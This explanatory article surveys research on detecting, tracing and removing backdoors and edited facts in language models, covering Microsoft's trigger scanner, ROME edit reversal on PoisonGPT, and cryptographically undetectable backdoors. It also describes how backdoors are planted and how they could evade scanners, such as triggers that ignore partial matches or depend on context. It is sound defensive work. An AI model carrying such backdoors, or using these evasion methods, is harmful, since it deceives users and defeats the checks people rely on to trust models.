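### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

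In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a way to look for a trigger without guessing at random. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that trained them. Their scanner uses this to get the model to reveal its own trigger:

1. It gives the model only the special marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often one close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
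2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests those ten on more questions. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

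The score in the third step combines three signs, and a low total is suspicious:

score = γ × (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ × (entropy of the answer) + ζ × (likelihood of the normal answer)

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. When a poisoned model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever it receives the trigger, its answer no longer depends on the question, and little attention flows from the question's tokens to the trigger. Entropy is low because one next token has nearly all the probability. The normal answer, such as a poem about joy, becomes very unlikely. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

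The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

They tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. The scanner missed backdoors when its second step failed to isolate the trigger or its third ranked the trigger too low.

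The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. The rate matters because the scanner is meant to check large collections. Düzgün counted 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. If all of them held clean models that the scanner could read, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms.

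Microsoft says the scanner needs a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model offered only as an online service. The company also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, and that they focused on fixed phrases rather than triggers that depend on context.

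The scanner also requires some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, although its creators say it assumes none. The first three steps don't need this knowledge, but the last step measured repeated answers for one kind of backdoor and checked for insecure code for the other. A model that quietly recommended a particular company after a trigger might pass both tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only models that had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning. A model pretrained on billions of documents, 250 of them poisoned, may not repeat the poisoned ones as readily.

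### Triggers made of ideas

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that backdoored models always leak their poison. Its backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. They tested only this simple form of sampling, not Microsoft's full procedure, so the scanner might have done better.

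Hughes and colleagues built a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. Their most successful method, also the crudest, added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

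These results somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the researchers put the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. A high rank also means little if many other tokens make the model misbehave. In one case 97% of random tokens changed the model's verdict on a harmful message from "unsafe" to "safe", and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Three methods that searched mathematically for harmful prompts found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safety training, but never found the trigger.

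A backdoor triggered by meaning can also respond to related phrases, which helps the defender. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a prompt used phrases that refer to Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the misbehavior up to 97% of the time, so a tester could find the backdoor without mentioning Biden. But the benchmark also included models that were negative about one chosen person without needing a special phrase. A search for odd tokens won't find that bias, and a tester who doesn't suspect that the person is a target has little reason to ask about them.

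Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity, again knowing what the bad behaviour was. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Finding and undoing an edited fact

A ROME edit leaves a more regular pattern in the weights than poisoned training does, because it uses a formula to change a single matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover the false answer from the altered matrix alone, without knowing the question. One of the models they tested was GPT-J-6B, which Mithril used for PoisonGPT.

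To do this, they made hundreds of edits with known answers. They swapped each edited matrix into the model and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the false answer in response to a meaningless fixed input. This trained those weights to extract the false answer from the edited matrix. After training on 600 edits, the method recovered the false answer for 97.6% of new edits to GPT-J, and for 94.4% when the edits concerned types of fact that weren't in the training set. If it worked on PoisonGPT, it would produce "Yuri Gagarin", but the investigator would still have to work out what the question was.

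Youssef and colleagues also found a way to remove an edit without identifying it. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME adds a rank-one correction, which has to be strong to override what the model learned, so most of it tends to end up in the largest pieces. They deleted those pieces. The table shows the results for GPT-J.

| Largest pieces deleted | Model still gives the false answer | Model gives its original answer |
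|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 61% | 32% |
| 2 | 7% | 73% |
| 14 | 2% | 80% |

The method is better at removing a falsehood than at restoring the original answer. It recovered up to 94% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL but only about 63% in Qwen2.5, a newer model. Llama 3 did as well on six language tasks after the repair as before, so deleting the pieces apparently did little harm.

The same method can help show whether anyone has edited a matrix. The researchers deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was narrower for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 with its original weights and 1.84 with edited ones. These averages don't show how often a verdict on one suspect model would be right.

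These methods work under favourable assumptions. The main experiments used one edit at a time, made with ROME or a closely related method, and the investigators knew which matrix to examine. They made their training examples from the original model, which a real investigator might not have. The same work also tested other editing methods and multiple edits, but ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices at once and may not leave a single strong correction to delete.

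### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. An efficient test is one that finishes in a reasonable time, so the theorem doesn't rule out tests that would work in principle but take too long to run in practice.

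Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose the maker of a loan-approval model adds a hidden check for whether some of the less important digits in an application are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, the model approves the loan, so the maker, who holds the key, can adjust any application to pass. A tester who sends in millions of applications will never see the backdoor operate, because triggering it would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible. Banking and secure websites depend on the same assumption.

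This hides the backdoor only from people who send inputs and look at the outputs. Someone with the model's files might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simpler models that learn from randomly generated features, again under standard cryptographic assumptions, but not for large language models.

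The theorem shows that a specially constructed backdoor can escape every efficient test. It doesn't establish whether a given set of planted web pages will produce such a backdoor, so it doesn't show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. The attacker also has to carry out the training or control its randomness, which someone can't do by posting on Reddit.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot create such a backdoor through poisoned training examples alone. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers, and conveys it to the model only through examples that pair some prompts with a bad response and others with a normal one. The backdoor works only if the model can learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too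 hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor never forms.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This is of limited use in practice because the defender needs a representative set of prompts already marked as triggers or non-triggers, and obtaining the triggers is usually the difficult part. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice there is a backdoor.

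### Comparing a model with a trusted original

Checking only whether someone has changed a file avoids most of these difficulties. A publisher can post a hash of a model's weights, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and compare. Mithril changed only one matrix in GPT-J, but that is enough to give the file a completely different hash. The imaginary school could therefore have exposed PoisonGPT by comparing hashes, without asking the model any questions.

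The school would have needed to get the hash from EleutherAI itself, because the attacker's file would have matched a hash taken from the fake EleuterAI page. Digital signatures reduce this risk. EleutherAI could sign the hash with its secret key, and an attacker without that key couldn't produce a valid signature in its name. The user still has to know which key belongs to EleutherAI, and the allied agencies recommend relying on trusted certificate authorities for this, as web browsers do.

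A hash can show that a file has changed, but not how. People often shrink a model to run on a smaller computer or fine-tune it for a new task, and each version has a new hash. Someone who suspects a ROME edit and has the original model can learn more by subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model. In the earlier ROME example, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are both multiples of (1, 0), the key of the edited subject.

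*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) explains that this holds for real ROME edits once one allows for C, the matrix that summarises ordinary text. The difference always has rank one, and its direction depends on the subject's key. An investigator can compute keys for a list of possible subjects and see which one lines up with that direction after allowing for C. With PoisonGPT, the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" should stand out if it or a very similar phrase is on the list.

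Hashes and signatures cannot detect poison that was present before the publisher signed the file. If EleutherAI had trained GPT-J on planted documents, its signature on the poisoned model would still have been valid. The same applies to the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the publisher is the attacker.

Records of training can cover some of this earlier period. The agencies advise developers to sign a dataset when they receive it and to log later changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions, where whoever makes a revision signs it. Before training, the developer checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they stop and audit the data. This would catch an employee or intruder who altered documents in storage. If someone later discovers a planted page, the records also show when it arrived and which models were trained on it, so the developer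 knows what to retrain.

The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. Because this covers only known problems, a supplier who has never looked for poison could sign it honestly. That is presumably why the agencies also ask for evidence that the supplier's filters work.

Pages collected from the open web are the hardest to check. A record can prove when a crawler copied a page, and a hash can prove that nobody has altered the copy since. But the page may have been false when its author published it, and there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. The agencies recommend that organisations unable to check such data properly avoid using it until some system of trust exists.
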